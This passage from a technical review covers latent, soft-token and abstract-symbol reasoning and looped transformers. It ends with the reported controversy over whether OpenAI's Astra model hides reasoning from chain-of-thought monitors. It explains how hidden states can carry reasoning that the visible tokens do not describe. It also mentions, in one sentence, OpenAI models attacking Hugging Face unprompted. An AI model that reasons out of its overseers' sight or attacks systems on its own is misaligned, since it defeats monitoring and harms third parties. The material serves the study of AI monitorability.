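Butt and colleagues describe single-attempt accuracy as broadly comparable across the three kinds of training, but for the two models trained on MATH, soft training scored more than 4 points below ordinary training. The advantage of soft training is that it preserves variety across attempts. Ordinary training on MATH lowered the 3B Llama model's score over 32 attempts below its level before training, and ordinary training on easier problems badly damaged the 8B model's performance. Butt and colleagues suggest that ordinary training makes models overconfident.

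Fuzzy training preserved most of this variety with hardly any blending, and it reduced accuracy on single attempts by less. The noise therefore seems to matter more than the mixture of words. *Learning to Reason with Mixture of Tokens* (2025) instead gets its randomness by drawing several tokens at each reasoning step and blending them. *Soft Teacher Forcing* (2026) needs no reinforcement learning and uses soft tokens only during training, where it mixes them with the correct tokens while a model learns from written solutions.

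### One attempt or 32

*SofT-GRPO* (2025) uses Gumbel noise in reinforcement learning and raises the probability of the noisy scores that led to correct answers. *A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts* (Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues, 2026) extends this to vectors that need not be blends of words. Its method, Soft Latent Thinking, replaces the model's output layer during reasoning with a smaller one that chooses among 12,288 or 24,576 learned vectors, depending on the model. These vectors start as the embeddings of tokens common in mathematical text, then change during training. The model mixes them using Gumbel noise, feeds the result back, and returns to its normal output layer for the answer.

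The table shows average accuracy in percent on five math tests.

| Training and reasoning | DeepSeek-Qwen 1.5B: one attempt | Any of 32 | Llama 3B: one attempt | Any of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, text | 58.1 | 83.2 | 25.8 | 56.3 |
| Reinforcement learning in text | 61.3 | 82.4 | 32.6 | 55.3 |
| SofT-GRPO | 61.4 | 85.2 | 32.8 | 57.1 |
| Soft Latent Thinking | 57.3 | 86.2 | 26.6 | 60.7 |

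Soft Latent Thinking had the best results over 32 attempts, but on single attempts it was about as accurate as the untrained model. With Llama, nearly all of its 3.6-point lead over SofT-GRPO at 32 attempts came from solving about six more problems in two small competition sets.

Getting at least one correct answer in 32 attempts is useful when there is a way to identify it, such as a proof checker, software tests or the reward in further training. For a person who asks a question once, the relevant measure is accuracy on a single attempt.

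The smaller output layer can't explain most of the loss on single attempts. When Koriagin and colleagues restored the trained 1.5B model's full vocabulary for soft reasoning, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose only from 28.7 to 29.5 percent, and the score over 32 attempts stayed at 80 percent. But the smaller layer does limit the model to one subject. On the coding test HumanEval, single-attempt accuracy was 54 percent with the layer and 70 percent without it.

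The 1.5B model used 7 percent fewer tokens than with SofT-GRPO but 15 percent more than after reinforcement learning in text. In one untuned trial on AIME 2024, Qwen3.5-9B used 60 percent fewer tokens than the original model. It matched the original's 93.3 percent over 32 attempts, but single-attempt accuracy fell from 76.4 to 68.4 percent.

### What the discrete part contributes

The training-free methods that beat ordinary sampling without a stopping rule all made one randomly chosen token dominant or nearly dominant. In CoTS, the soft part received only about 4 percent of the weight on average. The noise that Wu and colleagues used has a similar effect. At their temperature of 0.5, the earlier Gumbel example with three options gives weights of 0.29, 0.69 and 0.02.

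A dominant token keeps the input close to what the model was trained on, and choosing that token at random lets separate attempts take different paths. Accuracy dropped without CoTS's cap even though that version still drew tokens at random, which is evidence that staying close to familiar inputs helps. The results with noise are evidence that random variation helps too, and fuzzy tokens show that this variation can come from a continuous source.

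In models without further training, including the soft remainder usually raised scores by a point or two. It might help by passing information about the model's confidence to the next step, which a token alone doesn't do, but none of these experiments isolated that effect. The model doesn't have to follow several lines of reasoning at once to produce such a small gain, and the tests on blended inputs suggest that pretrained models rarely do.

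## Discrete tokens that are not words, and hybrids

Written reasoning is both discrete and in human language, so comparing it with reasoning in vectors can't show which property makes the difference. Models that reason in invented symbols help separate the two. Hybrid models switch between vectors and text, which gives some evidence about which parts of a solution need words.

### A vocabulary with no given meaning

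*Thinking Without Words* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2026) introduced Abstract Chain-of-Thought, in which a model reasons with a vocabulary of 64 new tokens. The tokens have labels such as A, B and AA, and their embeddings start as random vectors. Before answering, the model writes a sequence of up to 128 of these tokens between two markers, and the software blocks all tokens outside this vocabulary until the sequence ends. Each token carries at most 6 bits, so a full sequence carries at most 768, about as much as 46 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000.

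Training has three parts:

1. The model reads a problem, a written solution, a run of abstract tokens and the answer, in that order. Attention lets the abstract tokens read the written solution, but the answer can read only the problem and the abstract tokens. Whatever the answer takes from the solution has to pass through the abstract positions.
2. The model generates abstract tokens from the problem alone and trains on them together with the correct answer. It goes through the first two parts three times.
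3. In reinforcement learning, another language model scores the answers, and training makes the symbols and the answer text that led to high scores more probable.

The first round uses randomly chosen symbols, so useful information can pass only through the hidden states at their positions. The choice of symbol can start to carry information once the model generates the sequence itself. Since each symbol has an exact probability, reinforcement learning works without the added noise that soft tokens need.

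The table gives results for Qwen3-8B, with the average number of tokens (including answer tokens) in parentheses. HotpotQA questions require combining facts from several documents, and responses are scored by their overlap with the correct answer.

| Method | MATH-500 | HotpotQA | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, text | 82.4 (1,205) | 51.1 (527) | 23.3 (3,981) |
| Text, after reinforcement learning | 92.6 (1,671) | 58.1 (735) | 25.6 (9,343) |
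| Written steps removed gradually | 88.6 (169) | 52.7 (136) | – |
| Pause tokens | 78.6 (142) | 49.0 (173) | – |
| Abstract tokens, before reinforcement learning | 88.0 (173) | 53.7 (174) | 20.0 (2,195) |
| Abstract tokens, after reinforcement learning | 90.8 (144) | 58.8 (171) | 24.4 (3,438) |

Ramji and colleagues tested four models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. In all four, abstract reasoning scored within 2 points of written reasoning on MATH-500 and used less than a tenth as many tokens. The AIME result is less impressive than it looks because at most 128 of the 3,438 tokens can be abstract. About 3,300 were ordinary text, so the model was evidently still working through these problems in words.

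The symbols may also contribute less to the results than the training does. Gradually removing written steps, without putting new symbols in their place, scored within 2 points of abstract tokens before reinforcement learning on MATH-500 in every model. Only the abstract-token version then went through reinforcement learning, so the comparison can't show how much of its final score depends on the symbols.

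### Tokens with no content

Pause tokens, which served as a control for Coconut, are the limiting case because they carry no content. Filler tokens do the same job with fixed text, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 50, between the question and the answer. According to a discussion on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, filler can help because the hidden states at its positions can process the question, and the model can use the results through attention when it produces the answer. Filler before the question can't do this, because tokens can't attend to later ones, and it brought no gain in *Reading Between the Dots* (2026).

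Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, report that the older models Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler tokens on common question-answering and math tests. By late 2025 this had changed. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats to improve (no-CoT) math performance*, Greenblatt made Claude Opus 4.5 answer fairly easy competition problems immediately, and filler raised its accuracy from 45 to 51 percent. Removing the instructions that explained the filler barely changed the gain, so the prompt's wording probably didn't cause it.

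Open models show similar effects. When Kimi K2 had to recall two numbers and add them, 50 counting tokens raised its accuracy from 27.3 to 35.6 percent. On the same task, 50 dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy only from 21.1 to 24.1 percent, and a commenter on Redwood Research's blog reported no significant gain for that model. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (Jang, Yang and Augenstein, 2025) reports gains of up to 12.4 points on multiple-choice questions, with smaller models tending to gain more.

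The type of filler can matter a lot. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), Fibonacci numbers added 1.5 points to Qwen3-235B's score of about 90 percent on four-digit multiplication, but lists of animals or colors reduced the score to almost zero. Every type of filler helped the model count variables, and none helped with an arithmetic task on which it scored near zero. The model did not perform as well with filler as with written reasoning.

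*Reading Between the Dots* also moved the key-value cache at the filler positions from one problem to another, which swapped the answers. The continuous vectors at those positions held information about the problem, although the visible symbols held none. A legible sequence of discrete tokens can therefore accompany reasoning that it doesn't describe at all.

### Evidence of a code in the abstract tokens

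Abstract tokens could likewise provide little more than extra computation. Ramji and colleagues' pause-token model is a poor test of this. It scored below the untrained model, but the untrained model wrote over a thousand tokens of text, while the pause-token model wrote almost none. Their comparison of vocabularies from 1 to 512 symbols is a better test, because with a single symbol the sequence can vary only in length. Performance generally rose up to about 64 symbols, then leveled off or fell slightly, which suggests that the choice of symbol carries useful information.

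The order of the symbols matters too. Shuffling them lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 90.6 to 82.8 percent, while shuffling the steps of written reasoning lowered it from 92.6 to 81.6 percent. Before reinforcement learning, shuffling the symbols lowered accuracy by 4.2 points, so the model seems to have become more dependent on their order during that stage. Cutting the sequence to 32 tokens lowered accuracy by 6 points with abstract reasoning and 11.8 points with written reasoning.

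Ramji and colleagues take the effect of shuffling as evidence that the code is compositional, but it is weak evidence, because an arbitrary code also fails when scrambled. For example, if "ab" and "ba" are serial numbers for two unrelated methods, the order matters even though neither letter means anything. To demonstrate compositionality, researchers would need to show that a symbol, or a group of symbols, makes the same contribution in different problems.

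Ramji and colleagues also found that a few symbols became very common and many stayed rare, with frequencies roughly following a power law, as word frequencies do in natural languages. One symbol, F, became far more common than the others. The pattern was clearer when reinforcement learning followed the earlier training stages than when it started from random embeddings. They suggest that common symbols stand for ideas the model reuses, but such symbols can't be distinguished from padding by frequency alone.

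### Codebook tokens for the first steps

*Token Assorted* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives its codes a meaning before the language model learns to use them. A separate network compresses each run of 16 text tokens into one code from a codebook of 1,024, and a decoder reconstructs the text from that code and the problem. The language model then trains on solutions that start in codes and continue in words. The length of the coded part varies at random between examples, up to 16 codes, which replace 256 text tokens.

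The table shows the mean accuracy in percent on seven math tests. In the "mixed" version, each run of 16 text tokens had an even chance of becoming a code. (Some of the averages that Su and colleagues print differ from the mean of their seven scores, by up to 3 points.)

| Llama model | Answer only | All text | Codes, then text | Mixed | All codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 4.6 | 13.6 | 17.4 | 16.5 | 5.6 |
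| 3B | 6.7 | 25.8 | 28.7 | 23.4 | 11.8 |
| 8B | 9.6 | 33.4 | 37.9 | 36.4 | 15.1 |

Starting in codes improved accuracy by 3 to 5 points and shortened responses by 11 to 21 percent. Part of the 8B model's gain comes from four more correct answers on an exam with only 30 questions. Without that exam, its average gain falls from 4.5 to 3.0 points.

Replacing all the text removed most of the benefit of reasoning. Su and colleagues suggest that text left in place helps the model interpret the codes. The codes may also be too coarse, since 10 bits can't reliably preserve the numbers in 16 tokens of algebra. The success of Abstract Chain-of-Thought suggests that symbols can take over much more of the reasoning when training lets their meaning adapt to the task. In the 8B model, the mixed version did nearly as well as the standard one, so how much text remains may matter more than where it appears.

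On ProsQA, the method scored 96.2 percent with GPT-2, but Coconut's curriculum did about as well without continuous thoughts, so the score isn't good evidence that the codes help.

### Exploring in vectors and checking in text

*LaTER* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts reasoning in vectors and finishes in ordinary text. The model maps its last hidden state into the space of input embeddings and feeds it back as input for a few dozen steps. It then writes out its reasoning as usual, with the cache from the latent steps still available. In the training-free version, the model switches to text when its uncertainty about the next token passes a threshold or its most probable token is an end marker.

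They also trained Qwen3-14B to decide when to switch. As a control, they trained the same model on the same shortened solutions without latent steps.

| Version | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | Mean of seven tests | Tokens on AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 70.0 | 93.4 | 84.0 | 15,730 |
| Text, trained on shortened solutions | 73.3 | 94.0 | 83.7 | 12,687 |
| LaTER, no training | 73.3 | 97.2 | 84.5 | 10,661 |
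| LaTER, trained | 80.0 | 96.4 | 86.6 | 10,575 |

These text scores come from a model that reasons at length, whereas Ramji and colleagues turned off Qwen3's thinking mode. The trained version beat the control by 2.8 points on average. On AIME the difference was two problems out of 30. The control saved about three fifths as many tokens on AIME as the trained version did, so most of the saving came from the shortened solutions.

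Nearly all of the reasoning in LaTER is still in text. The training examples have about 41 latent steps each, while the model writes some 10,000 tokens on an AIME problem. The latent steps count toward the token total but are too few to affect it much, so the saving must come from a shorter written solution. Li and colleagues did not compare the latent steps with 40 pause tokens in the same positions, so some of the benefit could come from extra computation rather than from what the vectors contain.

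The untrained version with a fixed number of latent steps got its best AIME score, 63.3 percent, at 50 to 60 steps, and did worse with more. The version that chose when to switch was less reliable on other models. On MATH-500, it lowered OLMo3-32B-Think's score from 97.6 to 93.6 percent and an 8B Llama model's from 82.6 to 79.8 percent.

LaTER made a mistake that the ordinary text model avoided when counting the ways to fill the first three rows of a Sudoku. There are 9! orders for the first row, 56 ways to divide the second row's digits among the three blocks, and 6³ ways to order the digits within the blocks in each of the second and third rows. The text model wrote down each factor and got 9! × 56 × 6⁶. After its latent phase, LaTER left out the third row's 6³. Its uncertainty had stayed low throughout that phase, so it gave no warning. But the mistake appears in the written part, and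 a text model could make it too, so this one case only suggests that vectors are worse than text for keeping track of separate quantities.

### Vectors for predictable steps

*Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (Zou, Qi and colleagues, 2026) divides the work in almost the opposite way to LaTER. They built their training data from written solutions, turning steps that the model found predictable into latent steps. Uncertain steps, key decisions and calls to tools such as a search engine or a Python interpreter stayed in text. LaTER's latent phase is meant for open-ended exploration, yet both methods improved on their text baselines, so the evidence doesn't settle whether vectors suit uncertain steps or routine ones. Tool calls are a clearer case for text, because outside software needs an exact command.

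The model writes a special token to enter latent mode. A small adapter then converts each hidden state into an input vector, and training moves that vector closer to the embedding of the word it replaces. At first the model was trained only on the correct embeddings, but in use its inputs were its own imperfect vectors. Training it on those vectors as well raised the 14B model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 73.8 to 84.2 percent, about the same as the 83.8 percent from text training. Text models need this less, because even a wrong token is an input they were trained on.

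After reinforcement learning, the hybrid scored 88.2 percent on MATH-500 and the best text method 87.4, a difference well within the margin of error. The gains were larger on tasks that used tools. On WebWalker, which involves searching through websites, the 14B hybrid scored 49.5 percent and the best text method 40.5. On GAIA, a test for general assistants, the 8B hybrid scored 43.7 percent and the best text method 38.8. However, the hybrid's training included a reward for using both tools, and without that reward it scored 38.8, the same as the text method.

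Zou and colleagues estimate that the cost of generating answers to a million questions fell from $470 to $176 for the 14B model, and by a larger factor for the smaller models. The estimate excludes the cost of reading the prompt and running the tools. A latent step takes about as much computation as generating a token, so the saving comes from taking fewer steps.

To find out whether the model uses its latent vectors, they replaced them on MATH-500.

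| Change to the latent vectors | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.6 | 88.2 |
| Nearest token's embedding | 82.6 | 87.2 |
| No latent mode, text only | 80.4 | 78.8 |
| Order shuffled | 73.2 | 76.4 |
| Average vector | 53.6 | 58.4 |
| Vectors from another problem | 44.8 | 48.6 |

Unlike the chess model's thoughts, these vectors clearly matter. Yet replacing each one with the nearest token lowers the score by only 1 or 2 points. Most of the useful information in each vector is therefore which word it represents, and the model would do nearly as well if it silently wrote its most probable token at each step. The drop in score without latent mode may overstate how much that mode helps, as it did for Coconut on GSM8K.

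### Where legibility comes from

Abstract Chain-of-Thought keeps several practical advantages of a discrete bottleneck. The inputs always come from a known list, each choice has a probability that training can adjust, and a developer can limit and record every symbol. But an observer with the complete record still can't read it. In Ramji and colleagues' illustration, the reasoning about a car's round trip begins "C AE F A BB D". Researchers might work out what the symbols do, but further training could change how the model uses them.

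Su and colleagues' decoder makes their codes easier to inspect, but it can't recover the model's exact reasoning. Many 16-token passages share each code, and for a given problem the decoder can produce only one reconstruction from a code, which may contain details that the code doesn't specify.

The hybrid agents' continuous vectors are easier to read than the abstract tokens, because training keeps them close to word embeddings. Listing the nearest token for each vector gives rough text that is usually related to the problem. When the latent parts were hidden, GPT-5.6-Luna could still find the first visible error in at least 98 percent of failed attempts, but this test does not cover errors in the hidden steps.

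Legibility in these cases depends on whether training ties the medium to human language, and that tie may weaken. Zou and colleagues froze the adapter during reinforcement learning, but the rest of the model kept changing. The reward depended on correct answers, format and tool use, and did not measure whether the vectors still resembled words.

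## Looped transformers and the case of GPT-6 Astra

A looped transformer does more computation before producing each token. Unlike latent phases and invented symbols, it does not change what the model passes from one reasoning step to the next. The design, also called recurrent depth, became the subject of a public dispute in September 2026, when the news site The Information reported that OpenAI had used it in its new model, GPT-6 Astra.

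### What happens between two tokens

Take a model with 5 opening layers, a middle block of 20 layers and 5 closing layers, and suppose it runs the block four times. It produces each token as follows:

1. The opening layers turn the text so far into hidden states.
2. The block transforms these hidden states, and its output goes back into the same block, with the same weights, until the block has run four times.
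3. The closing layers turn the result into scores for the next token, and the software draws one.

The longest chain of computation runs through 5 + 4 × 20 + 5 = 90 layers, but the model stores weights for only 30. With the vector and text lengths used earlier, Sheffield and colleagues' formula gives 90 × 78 = 7,020 sequential operations, compared with 2,340 for a single pass.

Looping adds computation between tokens, but the model still has to emit a token after those 90 layers, like any other transformer. A 30-layer model that fed back its hidden state for 1,000 steps could run 30,000 layers without emitting a token, and the looped model would have to run its block about 1,500 times to match that. An ordinary model with 90 separate layers has the same serial depth as the looped one but needs more parameters.

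Looping a 30-layer model three times takes about as much computation per token as running a 90-layer model, and the passes have to happen one after another. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) adds that each pass normally stores its own keys and values, so the cache grows from 30 layers' worth to 90.

A looped model can therefore look good or bad depending on the baseline. The 30-layer model has as many parameters as the looped model but uses a third of the compute, while the 90-layer model uses the same compute but has about three times as many parameters.

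### From the Universal Transformer to Ouro

The idea goes back to the Universal Transformer of 2018, but research on it stayed at a modest scale for years. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) trained a much larger looped model, Huginn, on 795 billion tokens. Huginn has 3.5 billion parameters and only eight distinct layers: two opening layers, a looped block of four and two closing layers. During training it ran the block an average of 32 times, for an average depth of 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers.

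If x is the text, P the opening layers, R the block and C the closing layers, the model computes

e = P(x), s(i) = R(e, s(i−1)) for i = 1 to r, and p = C(s(r)),

where s is the hidden state, r the number of passes and p the probabilities for the next token. The starting state s(0) is random noise. The block receives e again on every pass, because a loop that saw the input only at the start would not be stable. Geiping and colleagues varied the number of passes at random during training so that the model would work at different depths.

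Their first two attempts failed. In one, the hidden states at all positions became nearly identical. In the other, the model learned to ignore the state from the previous pass, so 32 passes predicted text no better than one.

They also trained a second model with the same design and data, but it ran the block only once. The table gives accuracy in percent. ARC-Challenge consists of hard science questions, and SciQ mostly tests recall of scientific facts.

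| Model | Training tokens | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twin, 1 pass | 180 billion | 2.2 | 27.0 | 73.2 |
| Huginn, 32 passes | 180 billion | 10.2 | 29.2 | 80.6 |
| Huginn, 32 passes | 795 billion | 42.1 | 38.2 | 93.5 |
| Huginn, cut to 1 pass | 795 billion | 0.0 | 24.1 | 47.1 |

With equal parameters and data, looping raised the GSM8K score almost fivefold. But the non-looped twin used far less compute, since Huginn with 32 passes needs about as much per token as an ordinary model with 50 billion parameters. Geiping and colleagues write that looping helped most on harder tasks. The GSM8K results support this, but the gain on ARC-Challenge (2.2 points) was smaller than on the easier SciQ (7.4 points).

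Huginn did about as well as the first OLMo-7B, an open model, on most general tests and much better in mathematics. It was far behind the later OLMo 2, which was trained on 4 trillion tokens and scored 66.2 percent on GSM8K.

In one experiment with Huginn, Geiping and colleagues started each new token from the final state of the previous one instead of from random noise. Without further training, the model then needed one or two fewer passes to settle on a prediction. As with continuous thoughts, this change lets the state pass from one token to the next without being converted into words, so the model's opaque depth no longer ends at each token.

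In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) increased the training data almost tenfold, to 7.7 trillion tokens. Their Ouro models have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters and run the whole stack of 24 or 48 layers four times. The researchers started with eight passes but halved the number after the training loss spiked and the gradients became unstable. The next table compares Ouro, before any fine-tuning for long reasoning, with ordinary Qwen3 models about three times its size. BBH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

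| Test | Ouro 1.4B | Qwen3 4B | Ouro 2.6B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 67.4 | 73.2 | 74.6 | 76.6 |
| BBH | 71.0 | 71.0 | 80.5 | 77.7 |
| GSM8K | 78.9 | 72.9 | 81.6 | 83.1 |
| MATH-500 | 82.4 | 59.6 | 90.9 | 62.3 |

Ouro saves parameters but not computation per token, because with four passes the 2.6B model needs about as much computation as an ordinary model with 10 billion parameters. Differences in training data also affect the comparison. Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, but Ouro's last training stage included many problems with worked solutions, which may explain much of its lead on MATH-500. After Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned the 2.6B model to write long chains of thought, it scored 50.3 percent on AIME 2025, while Qwen3 8B scored 66.7 percent.

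Running Ouro for more passes than it was trained for made it worse. The table gives accuracy in percent, and "Thinking" marks the version that writes long chains of thought.

| Model and test | 1 pass | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B, MMLU | 41.2 | 60.4 | 66.7 | 67.5 | 65.8 | 64.5 |
| 2.6B Thinking, OlympiadBench | 19.0 | 68.6 | 75.6 | 76.4 | 69.2 | 39.3 |
| 2.6B Thinking, AIME 2024 | 3.0 | 52.0 | 70.3 | 64.7 | 56.3 | 39.0 |

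Most of the benefit came from the second pass. Ouro has a gate that can stop the loop early, and with an average of 2.5 passes it still reached about 66 percent on MMLU. Developers can save computation by stopping a model like this early, but they can't make it reason more deeply just by adding passes.

Nanbeige4.2-3B, a later open model released in July 2026, uses fewer passes, running 22 layers twice. Its developers found that a third pass improved the model further, but not enough to justify the extra computation. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, describes the model in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026), an article translated into Chinese in 机器之心's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*.

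They also tried sharing one cache between the two passes, which made the model worse. Sharing did less harm in Ouro. When Ouro kept only the last pass's cache entries for the text it generated, its score hardly changed on GSM8K and fell by 2 points on MATH-500, though it still needed the entries from all four passes for the prompt.

### Storing facts and combining them

To find out what the extra passes contribute, Zhu and colleagues trained small models on artificial data. One set of models memorized invented biographies and stored about 2 bits of information per parameter with or without looping, so the extra passes did not increase how much they could store.

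Other models had to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions modulo 23 without writing any intermediate steps. Each model trained on expressions of every length up to 10, 16 or 24 operations, and the table shows its accuracy in percent on expressions of the maximum length.

| Distinct layers × passes | 10 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 1 | 75.4 | 29.8 | 11.0 |
| 2 × 6 | 98.1 | 96.3 | 78.0 |
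| 3 × 4 | 97.9 | 95.8 | 92.2 |
| 6 × 2 | 93.4 | 88.5 | 35.1 |
| 12 × 1 | 93.6 | 94.4 | 34.8 |

The last four models all run 12 layers, so they use about the same compute. At the hardest level, the model that runs three layers four times scored 92.2 percent, while the one with 12 separate layers scored 34.8 percent. The task suits looping because it requires few facts and the same rules apply at every level of the expression. An ordinary network has to learn those rules separately in each layer that uses them.

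*Can a Neural Network Think Before It Speaks?* (Ge and Liao, 2026) reviews a more extreme example, small puzzle-solving networks that refine a hidden state over many passes and write no intermediate tokens. One of them, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, has 27 million parameters and learned from about 1,000 examples. It scored 40.3 percent on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, ahead of OpenAI's o3-mini-high at 34.5 percent.

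The network alternates between a fast and a slow module, but a plain eight-layer loop did about as well on Sudoku, so repetition seems to matter more than the hierarchy. In a simpler version, removing the connections that bring back the starting state clearly reduced accuracy, which fits Geiping and colleagues' reason for feeding the input into every pass. Ge and Liao leave open whether the approach also works for language, where there is often no single correct answer for the state to converge to.

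### The value of a pass at equal compute

Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, measured how the trade between parameters and passes works out for ordinary text. Every model in their main experiment ran 20 layers per token. Two opening and two closing layers ran once, and the 16 layer computations in between came from 16, 8, 4 or 2 distinct layers, run 1, 2, 4 or 8 times. From 116 training runs, they fitted a formula in which a looped model predicts text as well as an ordinary model with

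N(once) + r^φ × N(loop)

parameters, given the same training data. N(once) counts the parameters outside the block, N(loop) those inside it, and r is the number of passes. If φ were 1, each pass would be worth as much as a new block. If it were 0, repeating the block would add nothing.

They measured φ at 0.46. Running a block four times is then worth 4^0.46 ≈ 1.9 separate blocks but takes as much computation as four. A looped model with 410 million parameters and four passes did as well as an ordinary one with 580 million, but took as much compute to train as one with a billion. At equal compute, the looped models predicted text less well than ordinary ones, and the gap grew with the number of passes. For four passes, the gap remained in a test with about 20 times the compute of the largest main run.

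The value of φ depends on the design. Connections that carry several parallel streams between passes raised it to 0.65. Limiting gradients to the last few passes, as Geiping and colleagues did to save memory, lowered it to 0.38.

These models used fewer parameters and more passes. More recent comparisons hold both parameters and compute fixed by using mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some of their parameters for each token. In such a model, a designer can make the layers narrower to offset the compute of a second pass, then add inactive experts to restore the parameter count. *SMELT* (2026) also matched the size of the cache. Its best small looped model had 12 distinct layers and ran half of them twice, for a total of 18.

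*Scaling Looped MoE Language Models under Matched Budgets* (2026) tested much larger models, each trained on a trillion tokens. A looped model with 69 billion parameters beat its matched baseline by an average of 1.16 points on four benchmarks, and one with 51 billion parameters and a different type of attention beat its baseline by 2.29 points.

A small amount of looping can therefore improve a large model without adding parameters or compute, but the gains so far are modest. They are a plausible commercial reason to run part of a model twice, but a much weaker reason to run it 32 times. The best number of passes may rise with training compute, however. *Parcae* (2026) found that in models with 140 and 370 million parameters, the optimal number of passes grows roughly with training compute to the power of 0.40 when the parameter count is fixed. Ten times the compute would mean about 2.5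 times as many passes. The benefit of adding passes after training leveled off in those models too.

### The report about Astra

The Information published its report on September 1, 2026, about two days before Astra's release. The report relied on an anonymous source with knowledge of the model's development, according to *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026). The source said Astra used recurrent depth to do more of its thinking without writing it down. The technique would make the model cheaper to run for a given level of performance but harder to monitor.

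Safety researchers reacted before OpenAI responded. According to Hashim, Ryan Greenblatt wrote that if the report was accurate, this might be the worst thing yet to happen for AI safety and security. He worried most that OpenAI would scale up the technique until models reasoned almost entirely in vectors. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, responded with an expletive.

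*AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026) reports two further reactions. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford, policy director at the AI Policy Network, called the step "potentially reckless." He pointed out that investigators had relied on chains of thought to reconstruct an incident in July, when OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face without anyone telling them to.

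Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on X that the depth of the computation graph in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He added that OpenAI cared deeply about monitoring chains of thought, and that the technique was fragile and getting weaker for reasons unrelated to changes in architecture.

If the figure is right, it rules out the most alarming reading of the report, because a model with at most twice GPT-4's depth can't work through a long problem before producing its next token and still has to write down much of its reasoning. In the example with 10 outer layers and a block of 20, a second pass raises the depth from 30 layers to 50, which is within a factor of two, but a third raises it to 70, more than double.

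This statement isn't enough to determine how many passes Astra makes. OpenAI has never published how many layers GPT-4 has, and a model with half as many distinct layers as GPT-4 could run all of them four times and stay within the limit. The statement would also be true of a model with no loop.

Depth also doesn't measure how much a model achieves in one pass. Two networks with 90 layers have the same serial depth even if one can solve much harder problems without writing anything. Pachocki's figure is therefore good evidence that Astra doesn't reason through long chains of hidden states, but weak evidence that its written reasoning is as complete as GPT-4's successors had led people to expect.

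### What OpenAI has confirmed

OpenAI's public statements support only part of this account. Hashim notes that Pachocki did not deny that Astra uses recurrence, and when Hashim asked for more detail, OpenAI pointed back to Pachocki's post. Kahn states as fact that part of Astra's architecture is looped. He also reports that Pachocki and several other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible, which would amount to confirming some looping.

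Kahn also writes that Pachocki promised more details of the architecture. In the full statement, which appears in Chinese in IT之家's *OpenAI首席科学家回应“AI推理不透明”争议* (2026), Pachocki promises only to explain the non-architectural reasons that chain-of-thought monitoring is weakening.

OpenAI published research on those reasons on November 10. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers, reports that models reason better without a chain of thought when their pretraining makes them better at predicting text, and that "some architectural changes" have the same effect. The summary doesn't tie those changes to Astra or name looping as one of them.

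*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) still described Astra as "reportedly" a looped transformer on December 5, citing The Information's original article. OpenAI does not seem to have published how many layers Astra has, what share of them loop, or how many passes it makes through them.

### Shorter reasoning and the precedent

Astra writes less reasoning than earlier models. Some people took this as a sign of the loop, but Raschka disagrees. According to 机器之心's summary, he argues that a more capable model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less, so it needs to write less reasoning whatever its architecture. In OpenAI's previous generation, GPT-5.6 Luna used 80 percent more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol to reach similar performance, and nobody concluded that Sol was harder to interpret. Astra's system card, the safety report released with it, acknowledges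 a decline in monitorability, but Raschka sees no evidence that the loop caused it.

A short chain of thought doesn't prove that a model is looped. The chain may be shorter because the model has stopped making false starts, in which case the text loses only detours, or because the model carries out more steps between tokens, in which case an observer can no longer read part of the reasoning that led to the answer. Counting tokens can't distinguish these cases, and the comparison between Luna and Sol doesn't show which one applies to Astra.

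A better test would compare two versions of the model that differ only in the loop and match in parameters, compute and data, and measure how hard a problem each can solve with no chain of thought. The large mixture-of-experts comparisons show that such pairs are feasible. Only OpenAI could run the test on Astra's architecture.

Many critics would still worry even if the loop had no measurable effect on Astra. Several experts told Kahn that they feared the precedent more than the model, because other companies might adopt the technique and extend it until nobody could follow the reasoning. After Pachocki replied, Kokotajlo thanked him for keeping the depth low but warned that others might go further even if OpenAI did not. Hashim describes a view that any step that might weaken monitoring passes a point of no return, because it breaks a norm against trading monitorability for performance.

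The objection to this view is that an ordinary model also gains hidden depth when its developer adds layers, and nobody treated that as crossing a line. For a small number of passes, the objection seems right. But looped designs are easier to extend, since adding passes requires no new parameters, and Huginn needed no retraining to carry its state from one token to the next. Even so, higher costs and unstable training have so far kept most designs to a few passes, and Ouro got worse when run for more passes than it was trained with. The precedent is a real concern, but it depends on later decisions, and having twice GPT-4's hidden depth doesn't force anyone to make them.

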